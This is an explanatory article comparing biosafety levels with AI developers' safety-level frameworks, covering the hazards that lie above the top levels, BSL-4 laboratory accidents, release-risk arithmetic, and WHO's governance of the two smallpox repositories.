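# The ceiling of graded containment: hazards above BSL-4 and above the defined AI safety levels

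## How graded containment works and where its levels end

Graded containment sorts hazards into levels and requires stricter safeguards at each higher level. Laboratories that work with pathogens use four biosafety levels, from BSL-1 for harmless microbes up to BSL-4 for viruses such as Ebola. Starting in 2023, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) wrote similar schemes for their models, and Anthropic named its levels after the biological ones. Any such scheme has a top level, and a hazard can arise for which even that level's safeguards are inadequate. The ceiling problem is how to handle such a hazard.

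In the simplest form of graded containment, someone assigns the hazard to a level, looks up the safeguards that level requires, and starts work only when those safeguards are in place. This saves each laboratory from designing its own protection from scratch and gives inspectors a list to check. The scheme assumes that for any hazard people want to work with, some level has sufficient safeguards.

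### The four biosafety levels

A biosafety level (BSL) is one of four sets of laboratory practices, equipment and building features. The table below shows the example microbes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses to teach the levels. The last column lists some safeguards from a digest of the main American handbook, ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021). ABSA is an association of biosafety professionals.

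| Level | Microbes | Example | Some of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults | A harmless strain of *E. coli* | Gloves, hand-washing, decontaminated work surfaces |
| BSL-2 | Cause disease of varying severity; moderate hazard | *Staphylococcus aureus* | Limited access; a ventilated safety cabinet for work that may splash or create an aerosol |
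| BSL-3 | Can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* | Two self-closing doors in a row, inward airflow, a cabinet for all live agents |
| BSL-4 | Often fatal, with no vaccine or treatment | Ebola and Marburg viruses | Air-supplied full-body suits, airlocks, a sealed inner shell |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it, so a BSL-3 laboratory meets all the BSL-2 requirements and adds more. The US handbook for these levels, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which CDC publishes with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), is not law. Its foreword describes it as an advisory document and gives its core principle as "protocol-driven risk assessment", meaning that the planned procedure matters as well as the microbe.

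Pathogens are classified into risk groups, which newcomers easily confuse with biosafety levels because both are numbered 1 to 4. According to the University of Auckland's laboratory guidance, a risk group describes an agent's potential to cause disease. A biosafety level specifies the containment required for working with it. The two numbers often match, but they don't have to.

The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) gives examples of how risk varies with the work done on the same kind of agent, in this case one that spreads through the air, infects at a low dose and responds to treatment. Analysing the genetic material in an inactivated sputum sample carries a very low risk and needs only basic good practice. Growing the live agent in volumes under 50 millilitres carries a high risk and needs additional protection, such as a safety cabinet.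 Growing more than 10 litres to infect animals through the air requires a cabinet and respirators, and even then the remaining risk is medium.

Earlier editions of the manual encouraged the belief that an agent's risk group directly determines the laboratory's biosafety level. In the fourth edition, WHO replaced the numbered levels with "core requirements", "heightened control measures" and "maximum containment measures". According to ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, the heightened measures correspond to BSL-2 and BSL-3, and maximum containment corresponds to BSL-4.

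Containment decisions follow the same reasoning with or without numbered levels. WHO defines risk as a combination of the likelihood of an incident and the severity of the harm. A laboratory estimates the initial risk of a piece of work with no safeguards, chooses safeguards, and estimates the residual risk that remains. It then compares the residual risk with the limit it is prepared to accept, which each organisation sets for itself within national law. If the residual risk is above that limit, the laboratory adds safeguards or stops the work. A numbered level saves work because somebody has already established that a certain package of safeguards normally brings a certain kind of work within the limit. Nobody has established such a package for work above the top level.

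### How AI developers borrowed the form

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are "modeled loosely" on the American biosafety levels. The policy covers only catastrophic risk, meaning harm (on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

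In Anthropic's scheme, a capability threshold is a specified ability of an AI model that, once reached, calls for stronger safeguards. An AI Safety Level is the corresponding set of safeguards. Biologists similarly distinguish the class of a pathogen from the level of a laboratory, and Anthropic formally kept that distinction. In a footnote, the company reserved "ASL-3" primarily for a set of safeguards, while allowing that people would loosely call a model an "ASL-3 model" if its abilities merited them.

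A model reaches one of the ASL-3 thresholds if access to it would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already offer. Anthropic then had to put two kinds of safeguard in place. Containment measures apply even if nobody uses the model, because anyone who copies its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) has the model. At ASL-3, these measures had to make theft by criminals and terrorists unlikely, and theft by states expensive. Deployment measures apply when people use the model. Before release, for instance, leading experts had to try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it.

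AI models are harder to sort into levels than microbes. A laboratory can usually look up what a known virus does to people, but a new model's abilities can be found only by testing it. Anthropic committed to running such tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods, and also every three months. It designed the tests to trigger early, with a safety margin of about sixfold in effective computing power. If they triggered before the next level's containment measures were ready, the company would pause training. If a model had already reached the next level, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights, and its leaders would consider deleting them.

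The pause is a stop rule, a commitment to halt work at a given level until adequate safeguards exist. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic called the pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy. Anthropic (2026) later described the whole design as a set of "if-then" commitments and reported that two of its main competitors, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

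The AI safety levels borrow from the biosafety levels, but the upper AI levels were meant for systems that nobody had built, whereas the upper biosafety levels deal with particular pathogens that people have studied. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023 and compared its position to "building the airplane while flying it". It specified ASL-2 for the models it then had and ASL-3 for the next step up, and promised to define each further level before it was needed.

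### Three ways for the levels to run out

Even a fully specified top level of containment can be too weak. One example in the WHO manual is work with a pathogen that no longer occurs in nature. Maximum containment measures reduce the initial risk from very high to medium, and the manual has no stricter measures to apply. Some institutions would accept a medium risk, and the ten-litre culture of a treatable agent ends up with the same rating. But the scale is coarse and the ratings are only illustrative. In the manual's simplified matrix, a severe consequence counts as at least a medium risk however unlikely it is. Walls and suits make a release less likely but don't reduce the harm it would do in a population with little immunity. WHO accordingly makes its advice on such agents conditional, describing the safeguards the work would need "if the work is to be performed at all".

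Other hazards fall under separate rules, so the levels do not determine what is allowed. The standard example is variola virus, which causes smallpox. Its capacity for harm places it alongside Ebola, and ABSA International's risk-group database shows that the German, Swiss and British authorities all put variola minor, one form of the virus, in group 4. The NIH entry reads "Restricted" instead of giving a number. The levels specify how to hold an agent, while the rule for variola is mainly about who may hold it. Even a university with an excellent BSL-4 laboratory may not work with the live virus, because that research is confined to two facilities with WHO's approval, as George Washington University's *Variola Virus* guidance notes. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* identify them as CDC in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state research centre in Koltsovo.

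Finally, a level can be named without being defined. In Anthropic's 2023 table of levels, the row for ASL-4 contained only a promise to define its capabilities and warning signs before the company trained any ASL-3 model. The row for ASL-5 and above contained an ellipsis. In February 2026 Anthropic still described its levels from ASL-4 upwards as "largely undefined". A developer whose model reaches such a level has no requirements to follow or break. Biology has a mild form of the same problem. WHO declines to set one list of requirements for every situation that needs maximum containment, because it holds that each needs individual consideration by experienced international experts. Those experts can, however, draw on working laboratories and known pathogens.

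A remedy for one of these situations may be useless for another. Where the top level is too weak, people know roughly what the hazard is and what the safeguards achieve, so they can add safeguards, do the work in fewer places, or decide against it. Where separate rules apply, a hypothetical BSL-5 would change nothing, and it is more useful to ask whether the rules cover the right things and whether anyone enforces them. Where a level is empty, nobody can tell whether existing safeguards fall short until somebody states what they must achieve. Until then, the choice is to wait or to make an argument for the particular model.

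Filling in the missing content may leave developers with requirements they cannot meet. RAND, an American research institute, has a scale for securing model weights that runs from SL1, which protects against amateur attackers, to SL5, which protects against the most capable states. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that SL5 security is "currently not possible", so a developer that wrote SL5 into its top level would have no way to meet it.

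### Five responses

Regulators, scientists and AI developers have used or proposed five main responses to a hazard above the defined levels:

- Stronger engineering adds barriers to the top level, or builds a new level over it. It makes an escape or a theft less likely and leaves the damage from one much as it was.
- Fewer sites means confining the hazard to designated repositories, named laboratories that may hold an agent which all others must destroy or give up. There are then fewer places where an accident can happen and fewer people with access.
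- A stop rule halts the work until somebody has specified adequate safeguards or put them in place. It suits an empty level, provided that those who made the commitment keep it when stopping becomes expensive.
- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting. It takes the place of a ready-made level, and much depends on who judges the argument.
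- Prohibition forbids the work. A moratorium is a prohibition meant to last only until a stated condition holds or a review takes place. WHO observes that risk never falls to zero unless the work does not happen at all, though the benefits of the work then go too.

People often combine containment measures with limits on where or when work may proceed. The two smallpox repositories are maximum containment laboratories and also the only permitted sites, and WHO (2026) describes a mandate to inspect the one in Atlanta every two years. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a model came close to the next level before the company was ready, training would pause until the company had defined that level and built its containment measures.

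## What BSL-4 can contain and what it cannot

Accidents at BSL-4 suggest that the existing barriers usually aren't what fails, which weakens the case for adding stronger engineering. BSL-4 laboratories contain contaminated air very well, but workers have caught infections from a slipped needle and a leaking waste bag. At the equivalent level for animal diseases, a virus escaped through the drains.

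### Inside a BSL-4 laboratory

BSL-4 laboratories come in two designs, according to ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a US health department guide. In a cabinet laboratory, the pathogen stays in a line of airtight cabinets, and workers reach in through heavy rubber gloves fixed to ports. In a suit laboratory, workers use open-fronted cabinets and wear full-body suits supplied with clean air. The air keeps the suit at a higher pressure than the room, which is meant to protect the wearer even if the suit tears, as *Evaluation of the Operator Protection Factors Offered by Positive Pressure Air Suits* notes. Most BSL-4 laboratories use suits. *Decontamination Validation of the BSL-4 Chemical Disinfectant Deluge Shower System* notes that airtight cabinets are awkward for some tasks and generally unsuitable for large animals.

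*The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes the usual American routine for entering a BSL-4 laboratory. A researcher passes a security point into an outer changing room and takes off everything except glasses, including underwear and jewellery. The researcher puts on surgical scrubs and socks, then uses a badge and a personal identification check to enter an intermediate zone. In a suit laboratory, the researcher then puts on the suit and walks through a chemical shower compartment. WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* calls for a visual check and a pressure test of the suit before use. It also forbids working alone and requires a way to watch and record what people inside are doing.

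Fans keep the laboratory at a lower pressure than its surroundings, so air leaks in through any gap instead of out. *Maintaining differential pressure gradients does not increase safety inside modern BSL-4 laboratories* (Kurth, Weber and Reichenbacher, 2022) gives figures for the Robert Koch Institute's laboratory in Berlin. The pressure in its four airlocks ranges from 20 to 120 pascals below outside pressure, and the room for dissecting animals is at 240 below. (Normal air pressure is about 100,000 pascals.) Outgoing air passes through two high-efficiency filters in a row, so the second still works if the first fails. The American handbook prohibits recirculating air, whereas WHO permits it within the laboratory if the risk assessment supports it.

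Solid waste leaves through a steam steriliser with a door at each end, and staff use gas to decontaminate equipment that steam would damage. The laboratory must decontaminate all liquid waste, including water from the suit shower, with heat or chemicals before it enters the drains. Workers leave through the chemical shower with their suits on, take the suits off, and shower before putting on their own clothes. Staff inspect the essential containment and life-support systems every day, according to ABSA International.

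BSL-4 rooms are close to airtight. Under the Canadian standard that the Berlin laboratory follows, engineers lower the pressure in a sealed room by 500 pascals, and the room passes if at least half of that difference remains after 20 minutes. Kurth and colleagues calculated that a 60-cubic-metre room meeting this standard leaks at most 0.45 cubic metres of air an hour, while its ventilation moves 900 cubic metres an hour.

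One analysis concluded that the pressure steps between the inner rooms do no good. When someone opens a door between two rooms 40 pascals apart, the pressures equalise in under a second and about 24 litres of air move. A person walking through drags along about 760 litres, possibly in the opposite direction. The analysis also estimated that if a worker dropped a flask holding ten billion virus particles, about 2,000 would become airborne, because most of the liquid would stay on the floor. Regulators had written the pressure steps into national rules without any published analysis of whether the steps reduced risk.

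These are calculations, and two of the three authors work at the institute that runs the laboratory, so they have a practical interest in simpler rules. But the physics is straightforward. Once the rooms are airtight, another pressure step adds cost and complexity but almost no protection, and so would a stricter level made up of more such steps.

### Which agents go there, and why the levels stop

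The American criteria for BSL-4 cover dangerous and exotic agents that carry a high risk of infecting laboratory workers through the air and cause often fatal disease for which there is no vaccine or treatment. They also cover related agents with an unknown risk of transmission. According to Boston University's *Biosafety Levels*, if the immune system would recognise an agent as similar or identical to one that requires BSL-4, laboratories must handle it at that level until they have enough data to confirm the level or change it.

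WHO gives more weight to the laboratory procedure, reserving maximum containment for work that combines a high likelihood of exposure with agents that have the most severe consequences. Its examples include highly transmissible agents for which no countermeasures exist and agents with evidence of pandemic potential.

Neither set of criteria has an upper limit. Ebola virus qualifies for BSL-4, although it spreads mainly through contact with body fluids. A hypothetical virus as deadly as Ebola and as contagious as measles would also qualify, and a laboratory would receive the same instructions for both. The difference in harm between these two viruses could be far greater than that between typical BSL-2 and BSL-3 agents.

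The manuals contain some likely reasons for stopping at four levels, though they don't present them as such. They leave unusual hazards to local judgement. In the foreword to the American handbook, CDC and NIH write that no single document can identify every combination of risks and precautions, and WHO has much the same reason for not setting one list of requirements for maximum containment. There is also little demand for anything stricter. WHO notes that few maximum containment laboratories exist, because they are very expensive and most work doesn't need them.

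It is also unclear what a fifth level would require. BSL-4 already separates the worker from the agent and the laboratory from the outside. An engineer could add a third exhaust filter or a second shell, but these would duplicate barriers that already work. The ASPR guide lists further designations for animal and agricultural research, but they adapt containment to larger organisms and don't form a step above BSL-4.

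### Three accidents at the top level

In December 2003, a military scientist in Taipei caught SARS, a respiratory disease that had killed 774 people worldwide earlier that year. He had been studying the virus since June in Taiwan's only BSL-4 (also called P4) laboratory (CDC, 2003). According to investigators' preliminary findings, reported by the Associated Press, he was cleaning up before a trip when he found a torn plastic waste bag that had leaked contaminated liquid. The investigators thought he had assumed that the virus was no longer infectious. He opened a closed cabinet to disinfect the bag, according to BioSpace's *Taiwan Says Scientist Likely Got SARS In Lab Slip*. Inspectors later found the virus on a light switch and on the handle of an alcohol spray bottle.

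Taiwan's health chief told the Taipei Times (2003) that the scientist had most likely caught the virus by handling laboratory equipment without protective gear. Investigators said the laboratory's design did not require researchers to wear it at all times. Working without gear makes sense where a closed cabinet is the main barrier, but it leaves a worker exposed once he opens the cabinet. This account is uncertain because the investigators had not yet fully questioned the scientist. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2021) still described the cause as unknown.

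The scientist flew to a conference in Singapore the day after the spill. He developed a fever the day he returned, but stayed home for six days before going to hospital because, his father said, he did not want to cause panic or disgrace Taiwan. Health authorities quarantined more than 100 contacts, and nobody else is known to have caught the disease from him. The laboratory's filters and airlocks could not contain the virus once he was infected, because he carried it out in his body.

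The second accident happened in May 2004 at VECTOR, the Siberian centre that is also one of the two smallpox repositories. Antonina Presnyakova was working with guinea pigs infected with Ebola virus when her hand slipped and she pricked herself with a syringe, according to CIDRAP News' *Russian scientist dies of Ebola after lab accident* (2004). Bangor Daily News' *Ebola crisis rekindles concerns about secret research in Russian military labs* (2014) adds that she was drawing blood from one of the animals. She died two weeks later in a special hospital on the site. For three weeks, doctors monitored staff who had been in contact with her. According to The Moscow Times' *Scientist dies in lab accident*, VECTOR denied a newspaper report that it had been slow to tell WHO.

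The Russian scientist who died of Ebola was the third person at VECTOR to catch a deadly virus by accident. Two colleagues had earlier caught Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, and one of them died in 1988, according to The Irish Times' *Russian scientist dies of Ebola infection*. Another Russian worker had died of Ebola after she was cut through her gloves, even though she wore layers of protective clothing. The official in charge of military biodefence said this worker hid the accident from her superiors until it was too late.

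Similar injuries have happened elsewhere. In 2004 a mouse kicked a syringe that an American army virologist was using in a BSL-4 laboratory, and the needle went into her hand. *Management of accidental exposure to Ebola virus in the biosafety Level 4* (Günther, Feldmann and colleagues) describes a needlestick in Hamburg's BSL-4 laboratory in March 2009, from a syringe that contained Ebola virus. Both researchers survived.

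In the third accident, in August 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in southern England, where a government-funded institute and a vaccine company both worked with it. The virus rarely harms people but spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs, so laboratories keep it at the animal-disease equivalent of BSL-4. Official investigators could not prove the route, but they thought live virus from vaccine production had most likely entered the site's drains and leaked into the soil through damaged pipes. Heavy rain had soaked the ground, and vehicles from building works probably carried contaminated mud past nearby farms. The outbreak infected animals on eight farms.

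An independent review led by the microbiologist Brian Spratt found that the institute, the company and the government department responsible had discussed the old pipes for years without agreeing to pay for new ones. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) found that safety concerns or incidents had also preceded other laboratory outbreaks it reviewed.

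### What more engineering would have prevented

Better engineering would almost certainly have prevented the Pirbright leak, either through sound pipes or through a treatment that killed all the virus before the waste reached them. The existing standard already covers both, since it requires liquid waste to be safe before discharge. The site needed maintenance and someone willing to pay for it, and a stricter containment level would not have provided either.

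Engineering could have helped somewhat in Taiwan. A torn waste bag is much less dangerous if a worker can sterilise the waste without opening the cabinet. A lock could also keep the cabinet shut until staff have disinfected its interior. But the scientist was in a hurry and apparently believed that the virus was already dead, and people who believe that often find a way round a lock. His trip and his delay in seeking care were problems of supervision and health monitoring.

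The VECTOR death had little to do with the building. A needle can pierce a suit or a cabinet glove, and both designs bring a person's hands close to infected animals. Using fewer or safer needles helps. WHO tells maximum containment laboratories to avoid sharp instruments wherever possible and to limit working hours to prevent exhaustion. The current American handbook added needle-safe devices to its standard practices, starting at BSL-1. These precautions cost less than building a new class of laboratory.

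Engineering matters a great deal for other kinds of failure. At a Soviet anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979, staff removed a clogged exhaust filter and did not replace it, and the machinery ran for several hours. By the Soviet count, 66 people died. A second filter in series, or an alarm that stops the machinery when a filter is missing, protects against that mistake. Modern BSL-4 laboratories have such systems, which may partly explain why their known accidents are so different.

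### The arithmetic of a top level

Even a good laboratory has some chance of a release. Let *p* be the probability that one laboratory releases a pathogen in one year, whether through the air, in its waste or inside an infected worker. The chance that it gets through a year without a release is 1 − *p*. If *n* laboratories work for *y* years, and each year in each laboratory is independent of the others, the chance that none of them has a release is (1 − *p*)^(*ny*). The chance of at least one is therefore:

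P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*ny*)

Nobody knows the true value of *p*, so the following figures are only illustrative. According to the opinion article in the Taipei Times, there were about 59 P4 laboratories in 2021, rounded here to 60.

| Laboratories | Years | Assumed *p* per laboratory-year | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 45% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
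| 60 | 10 | 1 in 30,000 | 2% |
| 2 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 18% |

A probability that seems small for one laboratory becomes nearly an even chance across 60 laboratories in a decade. Cutting the number of laboratories from 60 to two reduces the risk about as much as making each one thirty times safer, and may be much easier. But as the last row shows, the risk still accumulates if two laboratories keep an agent indefinitely, and only ending the work or destroying the agent stops it.

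This arithmetic leaves out the size of the harm. Let *H* be the average number of deaths per release. For small *p*, the expected number of deaths is approximately *n* × *y* × *p* × *H*. Suppose a society will accept at most *L* expected deaths over the period. Then *p* must be no larger than *L* / (*nyH*). This limit shrinks towards zero as *H* grows, so any fixed *p* above zero is too high if *H* is large enough.

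For example, suppose the society accepts one expected death per decade from all its laboratories combined, and a release would kill a million people on average. With 60 laboratories, each could have at most one release per 600 million years of operation. With two, the limit would be one per 20 million years. That is thirty times less strict, but engineers could still come nowhere near demonstrating it.

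A clean safety record can't demonstrate it either. As a rule of thumb, if *N* laboratory-years pass without a release, we can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*N*. Ten years without a release at sixty laboratories would show only that *p* is below about 1 in 200. Those laboratories would need fifty years without a release to show that *p* is below even the 1 in 1,000 used above. The actual record is less informative, because people hide accidents and nobody publishes a full count of the hours worked. Dhawan and colleagues found 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the community. But their list covers many kinds of facilities, including vaccine manufacturers, and does not give a rate for BSL-4.

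The formula also assumes that every laboratory is equally safe and that accidents are independent, neither of which is quite true. Laboratories share suppliers, training methods and habits, and a badly run one can account for much of the total risk. More seriously, *p* depends on how much work a laboratory does. If 60 laboratories sent all their experiments to two sites, those sites might use as many needles as the 60 did and have about as many accidents. Having fewer sites lowers the risk if total work falls or if the remaining sites are safer than the ones that stopped. Smaller stocks and fewer people with access also make theft less likely. But closing laboratories can slow diagnosis and vaccine research, and the formula does not count the deaths this might cause.

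The harm from a release depends mostly on the agent and on how immune the population is. The infections in Taipei and at VECTOR are not known to have spread to anyone else, but an influenza strain that had been absent for about two decades reappeared in 1977 and spread around the world. Dhawan and colleagues attribute its return to an accident in laboratory or vaccine work. The strain was mild, and many older people were already immune. Some of the agents that worry biologists most would be more severe, and few people would be immune to them. One example is mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

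### Designing above BSL-4 for samples from Mars

No biosafety manual defines a "BSL-5". People use the term informally for an imaginary laboratory stricter than BSL-4, sometimes in fiction and sometimes to say that an agent is too dangerous for any existing facility. The closest engineers have come to designing one is a receiving facility for rocks and soil from Mars. Scientists think such samples are very unlikely to contain living organisms, but they can't rule it out, and they would know nothing in advance about an organism's size or effects.

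A Mars facility needs containment in both directions. *An airlock concept to reduce contamination risks during the human exploration of Mars* points out that BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories protect people from what is inside, which corresponds to protecting Earth from Mars. Scientists also need to protect the samples from Earth, because a single terrestrial bacterium could look like Martian life or spoil the search for it.

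Protecting the sample from contamination conflicts with protecting workers from the sample. A BSL-4 room draws air inwards, which could carry terrestrial contamination towards the sample. A clean room of the kind used to make computer chips pushes filtered air outwards, which would carry anything from the sample towards the workers. One solution is a double-walled box in which the gap between the walls has a lower pressure than either the sample chamber or the room. If either wall leaks, air flows into the gap, where filters clean it.

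In 2012 a European Science Foundation study group proposed that the chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle of 0.01 micrometres or larger should be less than one in a million. An earlier limit had been 0.2 micrometres, roughly the size of the smallest bacteria then considered. The group lowered it because biologists had since found smaller cells, as well as virus-like particles that carry genes between bacteria. If engineers could not meet the new limit, the group would consider a particle of up to 0.05 micrometres, but nothing larger.

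This target goes beyond BSL-4 because the study group stated the result a facility must achieve and left the features to its designers, whereas the biosafety manuals list features that a laboratory must have. That approach can work for an unknown organism because the limit can be set without knowing which disease the organism causes. But it is hard to prove that a facility meets the limit. By the rule of thumb above, confirming the figure from experience would take about three million trouble-free missions, so designers have to calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts. Such a calculation can easily miss a person who opens the wrong cabinet or a pipe that nobody maintains.

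Nobody has yet tested the approach on a real sample from Mars. NASA's Perseverance rover has collected rock cores for return to Earth, but in January 2026 the US Congress declined to fund the existing Mars Sample Return programme. China plans to launch its Tianwen-3 mission in about 2028 and return samples around 2031, so the first such facility to receive material from Mars may well be Chinese.

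## Smallpox virus and other agents confined to named laboratories

Variola, the smallpox virus, is the best-known hazard that governments have managed by limiting how many sites may hold it. CDC and VECTOR both keep it at BSL-4, so any protection beyond that level comes from rules about who may hold the virus, where, and for what purpose. No known escape has occurred since the declared stocks were reduced to two sites in the early 1980s. The rules have worked less well against undeclared stocks, and they offer little protection against someone who makes the virus from its genetic sequence.

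### From about 75 laboratories to two

Smallpox killed up to 30% of the people who caught it, according to WHO's *Smallpox*, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. After that, the remaining danger was the virus in laboratory freezers. In the mid-1970s, about 75 laboratories told WHO they held it.

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with smallpox. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She died in September, and her mother caught the disease but survived. A government inquiry concluded that the virus came from the laboratory, probably through a service duct. Experts at a later trial disputed that route, and nobody has established another. The laboratory had no airlock or shower of the kind that BSL-4 requires.

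WHO had begun asking laboratories to destroy their stocks or hand them over, and after Birmingham laboratories found it much harder to refuse. By the end of 1979 only seven still reported having the virus. Britain sent its collection to CDC in Atlanta in 1982 and South Africa destroyed its own at the end of 1983, which left CDC and an institute in Moscow as the only declared holders. Russia moved the Moscow collection to VECTOR in 1994.

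This process was cheap, quick and mostly voluntary. Laboratories searched their own freezers and governments reported the results. WHO had no power to search a laboratory that reported having nothing.

### Who approves an experiment

A scientist at either site who wants to use live variola virus needs WHO's permission. The Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research, whose members come from every WHO region, assesses the proposal, and WHO's permanent staff, the Secretariat, then approve or refuse it. In 2018 the committee assessed ten continuing projects and the Secretariat approved all of them, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). The *Summary report of the 24th and 25th meetings* (2024) explains that the research must benefit public health and that WHO's member states must have access to any resulting drugs and vaccines.

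WHO (2022) describes some of this work. To find new drugs, VECTOR's researchers tested 400 compounds on three related viruses and chose 15 to try on variola itself. CDC tested whether mice with human immune cells could be used to model human smallpox, a project that WHO approved in part in 2019 and further in 2020. All the untreated mice died. The drug tecovirimat fully protected mice only if treatment began on the day of infection, and half of those treated later died. CDC then asked the committee for its opinion on two possible follow-up experiments.

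In November 2021, CDC had 360 distinct samples of smallpox virus and VECTOR had 120 strains. CDC reported using live virus 28 times, 25 of them to test antibody treatments. Requiring scientists to justify each project probably reduces the risk of infection, even if projects are rarely refused.

The committee is not fully independent of the laboratories, since CDC and VECTOR have permanent representatives on it. Approved projects also tend to continue. WHO noted that every live-virus proposal its scientific subcommittee approved for 2013–2014 was a request to extend an existing approval.

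### Rules for the virus's DNA

WHO's rules also cover the virus's DNA, because someone with the complete genome might be able to make live virus from it. Under the 2016 version, no laboratory outside the two repositories may hold more than 20% of the genome, or roughly 37,000 of its about 186,000 DNA letters. The rules prohibit genetically engineering variola virus or trying to produce live virus from DNA.

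According to The Scientist's *7 recommendations on smallpox*, the committee had earlier proposed inserting a fluorescent marker gene into the virus to help test drugs, along with the 20% allowance for other laboratories. The current rules keep the allowance but forbid adding the marker.

These rules are recommendations to governments, and they bind a university or company only where its country has written them into law or binding guidelines. They restrict the physical DNA but not the sequence data. People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*, a briefing by a group that campaigns for the virus's destruction, notes that the committee has recommended publishing the genome sequences. Publication improves safety because researchers can check diagnostic tests and look for drug resistance on a computer without growing the virus. But it also makes the information needed to rebuild the virus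 available to everyone.

### Inspections of the two sites

In 2007, WHO's member states passed World Health Assembly resolution WHA60.1, which requires WHO to inspect both repositories every two years and publish the reports after removing sensitive details. According to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, independent experts usually visit after the laboratory has shut down for annual maintenance and staff have decontaminated it. They can then enter areas that are hard to reach while people are handling live virus.

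WHO (2018) acknowledges that the laboratory was closed when the experts visited CDC in May 2017, so they saw no practical work. They watched archived security video of staff transferring material instead. The BSL-4 infection in Taipei began with a torn waste bag and the one at VECTOR with a slipped needle, so the inspectors missed the kind of activity most likely to cause an accident.

The team did examine much else during its five days, and two members entered the long-term store. Two VECTOR representatives came as observers but could not attend the team's private discussions or hear the results. The team graded its findings from priority 1, where an improvement is advisable, to priority 3, where the laboratory must act immediately, and found nothing at priority 3. It closed an earlier complaint about air-hose couplings that trapped workers' gloves, and kept another open about training records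 that trainers had not signed. Because variola virus survives longer in the environment than Ebola virus, it also recommended a review of the evidence that CDC's disinfection methods worked. CDC had 30 days to send WHO an action plan.

The latest inspection of CDC ran from 27 April to 1 May 2026. WHO reported that the site still met international standards and that nothing needed immediate correction, but it identified some areas for improvement and again asked for an action plan. The United States had left WHO on 22 January, as CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced. In March, twenty senators asked in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) whether the government would still recognise WHO's role in inspecting the stock. The government admitted the inspectors for this visit.

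The latest inspection of VECTOR took place from 3 to 8 November 2025, before the American withdrawal was complete. A two-year schedule would put the next one in late 2027. WHO said in 2019 that successive inspections had found that both repositories met international standards. CDC staff have taken part in inspections of VECTOR, and the senators also asked whether they still could.

WHO has not always kept to that schedule. Its list shows no inspection of CDC between May 2019 and May 2022, and none of VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023. The pandemic explains part of the delays. In September 2019, a gas explosion during repairs at VECTOR burned a worker and broke windows. Russian officials said there was no infectious material in the room, but WHO did not inspect the site for another four years.

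### Destruction dates that passed

WHO originally meant the two repositories to be temporary. Its experts chose the first destruction date to give scientists time to sequence the virus, so that some knowledge of it would remain.

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1990 | WHO's expert committee sets a date of 31 December 1993 |
| 1994 | The committee proposes 30 June 1995, which WHO's Executive Board later puts off |
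| 1996 | The Assembly decides on destruction in June 1999 |
| 1999 | The Assembly allows retention until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | The Assembly extends retention and sets no new date |
| 2007 | The Assembly asks for a major review in 2010 |
| 2011 | The Assembly reaffirms its aim of destruction but sets no date |
| 2024 | Member states support further research with the virus |

The 2002 resolution, reproduced in the National Library of Medicine's *Smallpox*, called the extension "temporary" and required research to be "time-limited". The Assembly was to set a new destruction date when the research results allowed a consensus on timing. That condition is very hard to meet because a few countries that want to keep the virus can prevent a consensus, and the two that hold it have generally opposed setting a date. The Assembly put off destruction again in 2005 (Tanne, 2005, *World Health Assembly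 votes not to destroy smallpox virus*), and discussions in 2014, 2016 and 2019 did not produce a date either.

WHO has described the 2024 outcome in two ways. Its *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* says that the Assembly "endorsed" keeping the virus, with the next review planned for 2029 or sooner. WHO's *Progress reports* (2025) uses weaker wording, saying that member states "noted" the benefits of the research and that it should continue. Neither account mentions a new destruction date.

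### Arguments for destroying the stocks

The simplest argument for destroying the remaining smallpox stocks is that a laboratory can't release a virus it no longer has. By the release formula in the previous section, the risk accumulates for as long as even two laboratories keep the virus. Most people alive today have never been vaccinated against smallpox, so an outbreak could be devastating. Supporters of keeping the stocks reply that the virus may exist elsewhere, and that destroying the known samples would remove only one source of danger. That is true, but risks from separate sources add up, so removing one would still lower the total.

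A second argument is that the research has achieved its purpose. A 2010 review for WHO concluded that the stocks served no essential public health purpose, according to *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026). By 2018 most of the advisory committee thought that developing safer vaccines required no live-virus work beyond the studies already approved. Members disagreed about diagnostic tests, but most still wanted live virus for drug development, particularly for a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat.

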